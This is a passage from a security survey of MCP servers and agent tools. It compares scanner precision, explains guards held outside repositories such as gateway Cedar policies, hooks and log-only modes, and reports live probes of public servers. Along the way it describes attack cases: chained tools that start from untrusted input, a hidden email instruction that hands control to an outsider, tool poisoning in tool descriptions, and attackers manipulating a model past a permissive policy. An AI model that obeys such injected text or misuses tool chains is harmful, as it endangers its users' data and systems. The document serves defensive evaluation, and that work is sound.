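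*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SCAN-MCP, a tool for finding such chains. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, a language model judges whether the first could produce something the second uses, such as a file, or otherwise make the second usable. Fixed rules then keep only chains of at most four tools that start from untrusted input and end in a harmful operation. For each remaining chain, a language model drafts an attack and describes its expected effect. On 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 findings, 31 percent of which involve chains.

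### How many findings survive a check

Zha and colleagues tested SCAN-MCP and competing tools on 100 servers, which they chose to reflect the sources and programming languages of the full collection. Analysts tried to carry out each reported attack in an isolated virtual machine and counted a finding as confirmed only if the predicted effect occurred.

| Scanner | Findings | Confirmed | Precision |
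|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| A language model reading the raw code | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

SCAN-MCP's confirmed findings include 19 chains of tools. When the analysts ran only the last tool in each chain, the attack's effect never occurred, which is good evidence that these attacks depend on combining the tools.

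SCAN-MCP's filters for weakly supported findings raised its precision but lowered its recall. With the filters off, it produced 519 findings. The analysts confirmed 168 of them, including all 124 they had confirmed from the full version, so the full version had missed at least 44 real flaws on these servers. AI-Infra-Guard, despite its poor precision, found 43 flaws that SCAN-MCP had missed, though some may be among those 44.

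The 83 percent figure may not apply to all 27,123 findings, because servers with 50 or more tools produced 31 percent of the chain findings in the full collection but none of those in the sample.

Wang and colleagues checked 100 of AgentFlow's findings against the source code and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the other 27, text from a prompt could reach the tool, but AgentFlow overestimated what the tool could do. In 13 of these cases the tool read local files, in seven it ran read-only database queries, and in five it was a calculator with restricted input. Another reviewer might have counted the 13 file readers as real risks, because an agent that reads a password file can pass on its contents. That would raise precision to 86 percent.

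They also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no scanner findings, and found nine missed risks. At that rate, 2,500 such agents would have about 225 missed risks.

Other scanners did worse. Chen, An and colleagues (*Rethinking MCP Security*, 2026) collected 64,611 distinct MCP servers and got more than half of them running. Existing scanners rated 96.89 percent of servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of alerts by hand, fewer than half were true, and the scanners' results were inconsistent with one another. Even if every alert had been true, a label applied to 97 percent of servers would hardly help anyone choose between them.

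Scanners can also miss servers built to do harm. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that the scanner mcp-scan detected four of 120 malicious MCP servers generated for the study. Current versions of mcp-scan may do better, and detecting deliberate malice is a different task from detecting a missing guard.

The sharpest drop from findings to confirmed flaws appears in TrendAI's *Hunt Them All*, for which researchers at the security company Trend Micro had language models search over 19,000 MCP server repositories:

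| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| First search by an agent based on Google's Gemini | 17,558 |
| Left after the same model removed obvious errors | Just over 15,000 |
| Random sample from these | 2,287 |
| Left after a check by an agent based on Anthropic's Claude | 438 |
| Confirmed by people as exploitable | 93 |

The researchers confirmed 21 percent of the findings they reviewed, or 4 percent of the sample. They rejected 56 percent of the 438 because the model had not accounted for the context. For instance, one finding was that an attacker could insert a write operation into a database query, although the server already allowed such writes elsewhere. Another 17 percent concerned missing logins or permission checks, which the researchers had told the agent to ignore because most MCP servers have none.

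Many guard scanners report missing permission checks, which TrendAI did not treat as vulnerabilities. Its study therefore doesn't show what share of unguarded calls is dangerous, so the 4 percent can't be applied to a count of those calls.

The 4 percent figure may also be too low, since nobody reviewed the 1,849 findings that the Claude-based agent rejected. TrendAI assumes this agent kept between 60 and 100 percent of the real flaws. If it kept only 60 percent, the share in the sample would be about 7 percent.

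TrendAI's estimate for all the repositories contains a more basic mistake. TrendAI multiplied 4.1 percent by 19,000 repositories to get about 770 exploitable flaws, but the 4.1 percent is a share of findings. Multiplying it by the roughly 15,000 findings the sample came from gives a little over 600 flaws, and one repository may contain several of them.

### Three scanners on the same packages

If manual checks are too expensive, a company might run several scanners and trust the findings they agree on. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how this would work. ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for carrying out a task.

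The registry runs three scanners. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines, a static analyzer searches for suspicious patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses a skill's instructions and the capabilities it requests, partly with a language model. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills. In 82 percent of these cases, only one scanner flagged the skill. All three flagged 468 skills.

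Those figures make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is. SkillSpector flagged 49 percent of all skills and the static analyzer less than 7 percent, so most of SkillSpector's flags could not have matched one from the static analyzer. SkillSpector also flagged 79 percent of the 4,434 skills that the static analyzer flagged, well above its overall rate of 49 percent. VirusTotal flagged 13 percent of them, compared with 8 percent overall.

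Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the scanners search for different things. The registry's own review rated 206 skills as malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Of the 25,504 skills that the review gave the milder rating "suspicious", SkillSpector had flagged 75 percent and VirusTotal 13 percent. A language model assigned the ratings partly on the basis of the scanners' results, so they are not independent evidence of which scanner was right.

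Still, a company that blocked a skill only when at least two scanners flagged it would have let through at least 172 of the 206 malicious skills. No scanner flagged 50 of them, and the other 156 had only 190 flags between them, so at most 34 can have had two or more.

### Rules compared with flagging everything

A scanner that flags most calls should at least do better than a program that flags all of them. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for a related task. It tested whether static rules could identify tools or permissions that an agent's task did not require, using the lists in 1,187 agent configurations.

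They scored the results with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

In this collection, 43 percent of the entries were unnecessary, so flagging every entry gives a precision of 0.43, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.601. The combined set of rules found 91 percent of the unnecessary entries and reached an F1 of 0.654, which implies that about 51 percent of the entries it flagged were unnecessary. Its improvement over flagging everything is probably not due to chance, since the 95 percent interval for the difference in F1 runs from 0.030 to 0.077. A language model did slightly better than the rules, with an F1 of 0.695.

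The overall score also conceals large differences between the six sources of configurations:

| Source | Flag everything | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n, a workflow tool | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| MCP servers | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| InjecAgent, a security benchmark | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| SWE-agent, a coding agent | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Synthetic configurations | 0.763 | 0.842 |

For MCP servers and SWE-agent, the rules did no better than flagging everything. The rules scored best on InjecAgent, but Zhao and colleagues found that the order of its entries revealed the labels. Each list began with the tool the user needed, followed by the attacker's tools. A rule that flags every entry except the first, without reading any names, finds all 510 unnecessary tools and makes no mistakes.

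The 0.961 score is therefore poor evidence that the rules can tell necessary tools from unnecessary ones. The results for CrewAI and n8n are more informative, although their labels come from agreement between two language models rather than from people. Comparing a scanner's F1 with that of a trivial rule on the same data helps show whether a high score is meaningful.

### From a sandbox to a deployment

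The shares of findings that passed a check range from 4 to 87 percent, partly because the checks asked different questions.

| Check | Share that passed | What it shows about a finding that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Guarnelli's manual review (Python) | 80 to 85% | The function has the effect, with no check in view |
| Agent Audit's benchmark | 40 of 46 | It matches a flaw that experts had marked |
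| Wang and colleagues' code review | 73 of 100 | Text from a prompt can reach a tool that does something risky |
| Zha and colleagues' sandbox tests | 124 of 150 | The predicted effect occurs on a test machine |
| TrendAI's manual review | 93 of 2,287 | A reviewer considers the flaw exploitable in context |

The sandbox tests give the most direct evidence, because the analysts made the effect happen. But they also installed the server, prepared its environment and called the tools themselves, which supplied conditions that an attacker would otherwise need to find. Zha and colleagues assume an attacker who can already invoke the tools, either directly or through prompts.

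One of their confirmed findings is a server with a tool that runs any shell command it receives. If a developer runs this server in a disposable container that holds no passwords or valuable files, an attack works but does almost no damage. If a company runs it with administrator rights for an agent that reads customers' emails, a hidden instruction in one email could give an outsider control of the machine. SCAN-MCP produces the same finding in both cases, and a sandbox test confirms it in both.

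Cui's tests confirmed 22 sensitive behaviours in 13 repositories. One was a vulnerability, and another was still awaiting disclosure. In the other 20, protections or restrictions on use kept the behaviour from qualifying as a vulnerability under the tested conditions. These results show that a behaviour can be reproduced without being a vulnerability, but they don't provide a rate for the 23,866 candidates because Cui selected the cases for targeted testing.

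Sandbox tests can also make a system look safer than it is. Some of the 26 findings that Zha and colleagues failed to confirm needed a login or a storage service that the test machine lacked. The same attack might succeed on a company's system where both are available. SCAN-MCP also examines each server separately, while a real agent may combine a file tool from one server with an email tool from another.

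Even a program's developers may be unsure whether a confirmed effect is a flaw. Zha and colleagues reported that an agent using a widely used browser automation server could open an attacker's web page, click its upload button and send it a private file from the user's machine. The vendor first said the problem was outside the project's security scope, then changed how the server handles file uploads about two weeks later.

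## Guards enforced outside the repository

A scanner that reads only an agent's source code gives the same finding for a tool that can run any shell command wherever the tool is installed, even if some installations have a rule that blocks harmful commands before they reach it. The scanner misses that rule because it is outside the code, perhaps in a settings file on a laptop, in a cloud account or in a database.

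### Eight places that can stop a tool call

| Place | What it can decide | What holds the rule | What a repository scan finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness permission settings | Whether to allow, block or ask about a tool or command | A settings file, usually on the user's machine | The file, if someone committed it and the scanner reads it |
| Pre-call hook | Whether a call with these arguments may run | Harness settings or framework code, often with rules stored elsewhere | Sometimes the hook, rarely its rules |
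| Gateway policy | Whether this caller may use this tool with these arguments | A policy store, often in a cloud account | Usually only the gateway's address |
| Transport authentication and token scopes | Who is calling, and which kinds of operation they may request | The system that issues tokens, and the MCP server | The server's token check, if its code is in the repository |
| Service-side limits | Whether the request fits the service's own records and rules | The service, such as Stripe | The request to the service |
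| Database grants | Which tables, rows and columns a connection may read or change | The database | Sometimes a migration file, which *diplomat-agent* skips |
| Operating-system sandbox | Which files and programs a process may use | Container or sandbox settings on the machine | A container file, if someone committed it |
| Network rules | Which addresses a machine may contact | A firewall or cloud network settings | Nothing, unless the infrastructure code is in the same repository |

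A pre-call hook is code that the harness runs before each tool call, and the call waits for the result. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) lists hook points in several products, including `PreToolUse` in Claude Code and `on_tool_start` in LangChain. Uchibeke's system, Open Agent Passport, uses these hooks to check calls against a policy. Its refund policy denies a call if the amount is above a limit, the shop does not support the currency, or the reason code is not on a list. The limit is in a signed credential that a registry issues to the agent, so someone who found the policy in a repository still wouldn't know the largest refund it allows. A scan can find the line that registers a LangChain hook, but a scanner that looks for guards only inside the tool's function won't connect the hook to the tool.

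Uchibeke tested the system by offering attackers a $5,000 bounty. Under a permissive policy, they manipulated the model successfully 74.6 percent of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. This is good evidence that persuading the model does not get a call past the hook. It does not show that useful calls still get through, because a policy that denied every call would have done equally well. The protection also depends on the harness running the hook.

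An access token identifies the caller and can carry scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. Scopes are often broad, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lets a server choose the required scopes after reading a call's arguments. A shop could require an extra scope for refunds above $1,000. The specification makes authorization optional, and its rules cover servers that communicate over HTTP. A local server that exchanges messages directly with the harness takes its credentials from its environment instead. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with the changes.

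Database permissions can make an unrestricted query safe. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a setup in which the data service filters rows and columns by the user's permissions. A tool could then request every row of a claims table and receive only the rows that the user may read, but a scanner would find an unrestricted query.

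Sandboxes and network rules can control actions that never appear as tool calls. Suppose an agent runs a setup script, and the script deletes a folder. The harness and the gateway handle only the request to run the script. The deletion happens inside the new process, where the operating system can still block it. Uchibeke cites NVIDIA's security guidance, which warns that an application loses visibility once it hands control to another program.

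According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal for headers that carry a tool's name, these headers also let ordinary rate limiters and web firewalls apply rules to particular tools.

### One refund at a gateway

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a gateway for agents as part of its AgentCore service. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* puts a refund tool behind the gateway and limits refunds to less than 1,000 dollars. Suppose a shop does the same and also restricts refunds to its support staff. Its agent's program requests a refund like this:

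```python
result = call_gateway_tool(
    gateway_url,
    access_token,
    "RefundTarget___process_refund",
    {"amount": 2000},
)
```

The helper function, `call_gateway_tool`, comes from AWS's documentation. It puts the token in a header and sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway with `requests.post`. The shop's AWS account holds the following rule, which combines the tutorial's limit with a check on the caller's role:

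```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<shop-gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount < 1000
};
```

The rule is in Cedar, an open-source language for authorization policies. The placeholder `<shop-gateway>` stands for the gateway's identifier.

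Under the MCP authorization specification, an MCP server rejects the program's request with status code 401 if it has no valid token. The response includes the address of a document that names the authorization server, which issues tokens. The employee logs in there and approves access, and the program receives a token for this MCP server. The program must send the token with every request, and the MCP server must reject tokens meant for any other server. If a valid token lacks a scope that the operation needs, the MCP server should return status code 403 and list the required scopes.

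The gateway then turns the request into a query for its policy engine, which evaluates the rules. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the user's ID in the token becomes the principal, the tool's name becomes the action, and the arguments become the context. Other facts in the token, such as the employee's role, become tags on the principal. The model chooses the amount, but it cannot change a warehouse worker's role to support, because the role comes from the token.

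The engine denies a request unless at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. A support employee's refund of 500 dollars meets the conditions, so the gateway calls the refund function, but it doesn't call the function for a refund of 2,000 dollars, which fails them. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* shows that the agent's program then receives a tool result marked as an error, with a message that policy enforcement blocked the call.

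The gateway also writes a log record. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* reproduces one for a denied call, which contains the gateway's identifier, a timestamp, `isError` set to `true`, and a message that no policy had permitted the call.

The company's rule doesn't change the agent's code, so a scanner whose catalogue includes HTTP requests that send data would report the helper's `requests.post` as a call with no visible guard both before and after the company adds the rule. Afterward, the scanner would be missing a guard that applies to refunds of 1,000 dollars or more.

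For smaller refunds, the rule checks only the caller's role. It cannot check whether the shop owes the money, and it would allow a 2,000-dollar refund split into parts of 999, 999 and 2 dollars. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes other conditions that could help, such as the time of day, a score from a content filter and earlier events in the same session. A rule that uses those earlier events could block the split refund. But the program that calls the gateway has to generate the session ID and send the same one each time, so this outside guard depends partly on code that may be in the scanned repository.

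The policy engine also evaluates only tool calls. MCP servers can offer resources, which are data for the harness to read, and the gateway lets every request for them through. A company that publishes customer records as resources needs another guard for those records.

### Rules that do not block anything

A rule attached to the right gateway may still not block any calls. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings that can cause this, one for the whole policy engine and one for each rule. In log-only mode, the engine evaluates requests without blocking them, so a company can test a rule on real traffic before enforcing it.

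The two settings can have opposite effects. The shop's only rule is a permission, so if an administrator set that rule to log-only, the default denial would block every refund. If the administrator set the whole engine to log-only, the gateway would let every refund through, including one of $2,000.

An auditor can easily misread the settings. In AWS's sample list of rules, a log-only rule has the status "ACTIVE", because status and enforcement mode are separate fields. The engine's mode, set in the gateway's configuration, takes precedence over the mode of any rule. Ordinary logs may not show which calls the policy would have denied. When Classmethod tested log-only mode, the records for those calls looked the same as the records for allowed calls. AWS reports the difference in traces and metrics, including a count of requests whose outcome a log-only rule would have changed.

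### Why framework code scores worst

OpenAI's framework packages had the highest share of calls with no visible guard in the TypeScript scan, at 94 percent, partly because frameworks leave enforcement to whoever deploys them. Guarnelli expects the guards to be mostly in middleware (code that handles requests on their way to a function), in a gateway, or in other parts of the running system, and does not blame carelessness. The scanner counts the calls before anyone has added these guards.

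This explanation is plausible, but the scan does not test it. OpenAI's example programs for the framework did little better, at 88 percent. Example code is usually simplified, so real products may have more guards. But the scan would find the same 94 percent share whether deployers add every missing guard or none.

Some large companies enforce rules at a gateway. Uber has put access to more than 800 MCP servers and 5,000 tools behind one, according to InfoQ's *Uber Builds MCP Gateway to Govern Access to 800+ Servers* (2026). Snap's *MCP Gateway* describes another, which covers more than 60 servers and 1,100 tools. In one week of October 2026, employees and Casper, an agent that works on their behalf, made about 1.6 million tool calls through it, and automated programs made several million more. A scan of any one of these servers would miss the access rules at the gateway. However, these figures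 measure traffic and don't show how strict the rules are.

The opposite error is to assume that a gateway protects a call that never passes through it. A gateway's rules apply only to traffic that a company routes through it.

### Where to look for outside guards

Infrastructure code is a good place to start looking for these guards. It consists of files from which a program such as Terraform creates gateways, databases and network rules, and companies often keep it in a separate repository. It may be incomplete. For example, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policyを試してみた*, a walkthrough in Japanese, creates a policy engine with Terraform but uses a separate command to create the Cedar rule, because its version of Terraform's AWS plug-in could not. The Terraform file contains the rule's text, but the spending limit is a variable whose value a reader has to look up.

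Names can also mislead someone searching for guards. The same plug-in has an item called a resource policy, which controls who may call the gateway or the agent, according to AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. It is not a Cedar rule and does not limit the amount of a refund. In the Cedar rule, the tool's name includes the gateway's label for the service behind it, so someone who searches a policy repository for the Python function `issue_refund` could overlook the rule on `RefundTarget___process_refund`.

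The live cloud account is better evidence of these guards than the repository's files. Trend Micro publishes an audit routine that checks whether each AgentCore gateway in every AWS region has a policy engine. For each engine, the auditor still has to look up both enforcement modes and find the rule that covers the tool in question.

Some repositories also contain permission settings for the agent that a developer uses to write the code. In Claude Code, the file `settings.local.json` lists commands that the agent may run without asking, commands that need confirmation, and commands that it may not run. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 of these files from public GitHub repositories and counted what they allow:

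| Setting | Share of files |
|---|---|
| `find` runs without asking | 29.0% |
| `rm`, which deletes files, runs without asking | 22.2% |
| `curl`, which downloads or sends data, runs without asking | 21.3% |
| `git push`, which publishes code, runs without asking | 19.7% |
| Python scripts run without asking | 14.5% |
| The file blocks at least one command | 1.1% |

Each "allow" entry removes a guard, because the harness no longer prompts for confirmation. These files therefore reveal missing guards more often than existing ones. The entries can also permit more than a developer intended. The `find` command can start any other program and a Python script can delete files, so allowing either one in effect allows deletion too.

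The shares may be higher or lower among Claude Code users in general, because developers don't normally commit this file and those who do may be less careful. UpGuard also did not collect Claude Code's other settings files, which can contain rules that block commands. And the file describes a developer's own machine, so it is weak evidence about the server where the finished product runs. Some developers do publish the file with their code, though. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* reports that the security company Lakera found it in 428 of about 46,500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code.

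Comments in the code can also point reviewers to a guard. Guarnelli's example, `// checked:ok — protected by middleware/approval.ts`, names a file that a reviewer can read. None of the calls in the three scanned TypeScript codebases had such a comment, but this isn't evidence against their developers, because the comment is a convention of Guarnelli's own scanner.

The remaining information has to come from the operator, the person or team that runs the installation. For each important tool, useful questions include:

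- Under whose identity does the call reach the final service?
- Which rule covers the tool, and does the system enforce it or only log it?
- What happens to the call if the policy service is down?
- Who can change the rule, and who reviews the change?
- Can you show a record of a call that the rule denied?

When Snap's engineers connected one of their first MCP servers to a central gateway, the receiving service rejected a call because it came from the server's own account and not from the engineer who had asked for it. If that account had held broad permissions, the call might have succeeded for people who had no right to make it. When an agent makes a restricted call for a person, Snap now requires both the agent and the person to have permission.

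A record of a denial is stronger evidence than a rule's text because it shows the rule was in force for that tool at that time. An operator without such a record can produce one by testing the tool with a forbidden amount. AWS's tutorial ends with such a test, a request to refund $2,000.

### Beside the call or at a shared boundary

Guarnelli argues that guards belong in the code, next to the call. In an ordinary web application, a person reaches a payment through forms and confirmation pages, which contain many of the checks. An agent has no such pages, so Guarnelli concludes the checks must move to the function itself.

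AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for a boundary outside both the agent and its tools. It concedes that checks in code are more robust than instructions to the model, but says they are hard to audit when scattered across many tools and services. Both AWS and Guarnelli have an interest in where guards are placed, because AWS sells such a boundary and Guarnelli's scanner can recognise only guards in code.

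The case for a shared boundary is strongest for rules that apply to many tools. A company with fifty agents can lower its refund limit in one place without changing any of them. It can also check the rules for contradictions, since Cedar has no loops and is simple enough to analyze mathematically. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds below 100 dollars for gold customers, while another forbids refunds below 500 dollars for gold and platinum customers. A forbidding rule always overrides a permitting one, so gold customers could get no refunds at all. AWS's analysis detects this conflict before the rules take effect. Finding the same contradiction between checks in two Python functions would be much harder.

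But a guard in the code can use facts that the gateway lacks. The shop's `authorize()` function can look up the order and check whether the customer has already received a refund, while the gateway has only the token, the request and perhaps the session's history. Another company that installs the program also gets the guard in its code, but not the gateway's rule, which stays in the first company's account. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* likewise argues that a gateway is not enough, and recommends enforcing rules at the earliest points that a company can trust.

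A company can also keep its rules separate from the code and still apply them at the point where the agent calls a tool. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes checking Cedar rules inside an agent framework. The framework denies any call that no rule permits, and denies all calls if it cannot identify the user. The rules can also take into account the number of calls made so far. If the developer keeps the rules in the agent's repository, a scanner could read them.

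*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining sandboxes with static analysis. Tool developers wrap each effect, such as a file write, in a small sandbox. With every call, the harness sends the rule that the sandbox should apply, such as allowing writes only to the project's folder. Static analysis verifies that every effect has a sandbox and that the code does not alter the rule. In a preliminary test on one real MCP server, the analysis verified the sandboxes and found effects without one. The approach requires tool developers to cooperate. It also requires analyzing the tool's code, which is difficult when the tool is proprietary or runs on another company's machines.

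The best place for each guard on the shop's refunds depends on the facts it needs. The gateway has the caller's role and the amount, so it can enforce the 1,000-dollar limit for every agent. `authorize()` should check whether the customer has a claim. Stripe limits refunds to the unrefunded part of the charge for every program that uses the shop's account. A scanner would credit at most one of these three guards, the `authorize()` check in the code.

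## What tests of running systems show

A test request to a running server must pass every guard before it reaches a tool, including guards that a repository scan misses. If a gateway refuses a harmful request, the tester sees the refusal, even if the code behind the gateway has no check of its own. In July 2026, Padilla tested MCP servers on the public internet this way, without credentials.

### 640 servers on the open internet

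No complete directory of MCP servers exists, so Padilla collected candidate addresses from eleven sources: public logs of website certificates, the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, the package registries npm and PyPI, the MCP directories Smithery, glama.ai and pulsemcp.com, and the internet scanning services Censys, FOFA and Shodan. A program then sent each address the opening message of an MCP session, and Padilla counted those that gave a valid reply as confirmed servers.

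| Date in July 2026 | Candidate addresses | Confirmed servers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

The runs confirmed 640 different servers, many of them more than once. Padilla tested 414 of these with a second program, Corvus. The rest rejected every probe, gave replies that Corvus could not use, or went offline before the test. Thirteen of Corvus's 34 test modules examine a server's descriptions of its tools. The other 21 send requests, such as one with a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. Padilla then reviewed the stronger results by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities.

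One document search tool inserted the user's text directly into a database query. When Padilla sent text that made the query's condition true for every record, the response was much larger than usual. Padilla also gave a tool that fetches web pages an internal address from which machines in Amazon's cloud can obtain credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. Padilla infers that the credentials were accessible. The delay is weaker evidence than the database result, because a request that gets no answer can also be slow, and Padilla chose not to retrieve anything for ethical reasons.

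Padilla argues that analyzing the source code alone would not have revealed such flaws. That is doubtful for these two, since data-flow analyzers are built to follow a tool's argument into a database query or a web request. The live test also showed that a stranger could reach the flaw in a working installation.

The 68 reports can't be used to calculate the share of servers that are vulnerable. Each report names a software package and a range of versions, so one report may cover several of the tested servers, and several reports may apply to one server. The reports do show that live servers have serious flaws, although a single researcher confirmed them all. Corvus's results before that review are less reliable. For instance, it flagged 38 servers for command injection, but Padilla has not yet measured how often its modules are right.

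Padilla also counted 687 tools that offer to run shell commands without asking for a credential. This count comes mainly from the tools' names and descriptions, so it has some of the weaknesses of a static scan.

### What the percentages include

Of the 414 tested servers, 380 (91.8 percent) did not use OAuth, a standard that lets users grant a program limited access to an account. The choice of servers raises this share, because Padilla did not test servers that required authentication in reply to the opening message. A server without OAuth may also still require a fixed token or an API key. In the 21 July run, 106 of the 464 confirmed servers (23 percent) let anyone call their tools without a credential.

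A larger survey did include such servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers through FOFA and Shodan. About 41 percent required no authentication, 29 percent used a fixed token or key, and 30 percent used OAuth. These figures describe internet-facing servers in general better than Padilla's do.

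An open server may not be worth attacking. Most of those in a random sample that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations, but one that its owner had meant for internal use gave anyone access to more than 5,000 company records, including customers' names and phone numbers. Logins can also be defective. All 119 OAuth servers the researchers could test had at least one flaw in how they handled authorization.

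The loss of 193 of the 464 servers (41.6 percent) between 21 and 24 July also needs careful interpretation. Padilla suggests that many of the missing servers were previews, automated test runs or programs on developers' laptops. Some may have been offline only briefly. The scan may also have worked better on some days than others, since confirmed servers more than tripled between 18 and 21 July while candidates rose by only 13 percent.

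Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a much slower decline in *MCPEvol-Bench*, which ran weekly checks on 1,869 servers listed on Smithery. The share that worked fell from 72.7 percent in the first week to 52.0 percent in the twelfth. If Padilla's 41.6 percent had disappeared for good every three days, almost none would have been left. Servers on one hosting platform may be more stable than the rest, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. Padilla's figure is better read as a warning that test results can be out of date within days than as a steady rate of loss.

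The servers that Padilla rated critical also lasted longer than the others. Of the 41 rated critical on 21 July, nine (22 percent) were missing three days later, so the rapid turnover limits exposure less than the overall figure suggests.

These searches cover only servers that a stranger could find. They miss servers behind a private gateway, such as those at Uber and Snap, and local servers, which Padilla thinks may be the majority. A private gateway is itself a precaution, so the rates of missing logins on the open internet probably overstate the problem at companies that use one. But those companies' servers might have fewer checks in their own code, because their developers relied on the gateway.

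These tests also measure only what an outsider can do. A shop's refund server could block every outsider and still let the shop's own agent refund the wrong customer.

### Scans of published servers

Repository studies examine published code, whether or not anyone runs it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,899 open-source MCP servers, 343 from an official collection and 1,556 from GitHub. The general-purpose analyzer SonarQube found vulnerabilities in 7.2 percent of them, most often exposed passwords or keys. The scanner mcp-scan reported tool poisoning in 5.5 percent. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description.

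The 7.2 percent figure and Padilla's 91.8 percent can both be right, because SonarQube looked for flaws in code and Padilla recorded the type of login at a live address. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) allows a closer comparison. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry, where anyone can publish, and found signs of unauthenticated network access in 9.6 percent. Kraishan then checked a sample of these findings by hand, judged 71 percent correct, and lowered the estimate to 6.8 percent.

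That result is far below the 41 percent of live servers that Zhou and colleagues found open, but both results can be right. The registry includes many local servers, which do not need a network login. Kraishan's scanner may also miss some open servers because it searches for lines that open a server up, such as a setting that turns authentication off. A developer who never adds a login may leave no such line.

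The results for tool poisoning differ even more. Kraishan's scan found none in 14,353 servers, while Corvus flagged 47 of 414 (11 percent). Kraishan's patterns detect only overt instructions, while Corvus also checks for tools that change during a session. These differences in detection probably explain much of the gap, so one study's rate cannot be used to check the other's.

### From a repository to an installation

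An installed server may be older or newer than the scanned code. Anthropic's Git MCP server had a tool, `git_add`, that accepted paths to files outside the project. An attacker who could influence the path could have the tool add a private key to the project's pending changes, and a second tool would then show the key to the model. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that release 2026.1.14 fixed this flaw. A scan of the current code would not find it, but a laptop with an older release still has it.

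Such changes are common. Liu and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of 515 servers and found that 54.6 percent of the original tools had changed or disappeared. Large scans can also take a long time to publish. Zha and colleagues collected their servers between April and July 2025, more than a year before their results came out, so some of their findings may concern tools that now work differently.

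Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 registry servers with more than one version (4.2 percent) had moved to a different host while keeping their name. Most of these moves are probably routine, but the protocol does not notify a company that reviewed the old host of the change.

Whether a flaw does harm can depend on how the tool is configured, and Huang and colleagues tested this. For each tool, they placed a fake credential outside the folders the tool should need. They then ran, in order, an attack without a sandbox, an ordinary request inside a sandbox, and the same attack inside the sandbox. In 150 cases, the attack worked without the sandbox and failed inside it, while the ordinary request still succeeded.

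The server's code was the same in all three runs, so only the sandbox caused the difference in results. The experiment does not show how often a sandbox would help, because Huang and colleagues counted only cases that passed all three tests. The 150 cases also do not give a precision for the 10,304 findings of their static scan, because they tested selected candidates and one finding can affect several tools.

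An operator may also run a server behind a proxy that requires a login, or wrap it in a script that hides a dangerous tool. Some companies copy a public server and edit the copy privately. A scan of the public original then doesn't show which checks the company added or removed.

Much published code may never run anywhere important. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined six marketplaces and classified more than half of the projects as low-value or abandoned. The median server in Kraishan's collection had one GitHub star, which users give to projects that interest them. Stars do not measure installations, but a repository with one star is unlikely to have been installed thousands of times.

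A popular repository may have thousands of installations, but a repository scan counts it once. Suppose a scan finds flaws in 7 of 100 repositories. One of the 100 has 9,000 installations and the others have 10 each, for a total of 9,990. The scan's result is 7 percent whether or not the popular repository is among the seven, but the share of installations with flawed code is 91 percent (9,060) if it is and 0.7 percent (70) if it is not.

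### Getting published code to run

Researchers can close part of this gap by installing published servers and calling their tools, but many servers won't start. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, tried this with 100 popular repositories related to MCP:

| Result | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Completed a basic test | 35 |
| Failed to build | 19 |
| Failed to start or to open an MCP session | 31 |
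| Tool call failed or timed out | 6 |
| Could not be prepared for a test | 9 |

The failures came mostly from missing dependencies, missing credentials and unclear instructions for starting the program. Repositories devoted to a single MCP server succeeded much more often (28 of 42) than those that only included some MCP code (7 of 49).

Other projects have had more success, partly because they chose different code or set an easier test. Chen and colleagues got more than half of their servers running. After excluding archived projects and hosted services, Huang and colleagues started 86 percent of Python servers, 73 percent of those written for Node (the main system for running JavaScript outside a browser), and 12 percent of those written in Rust.

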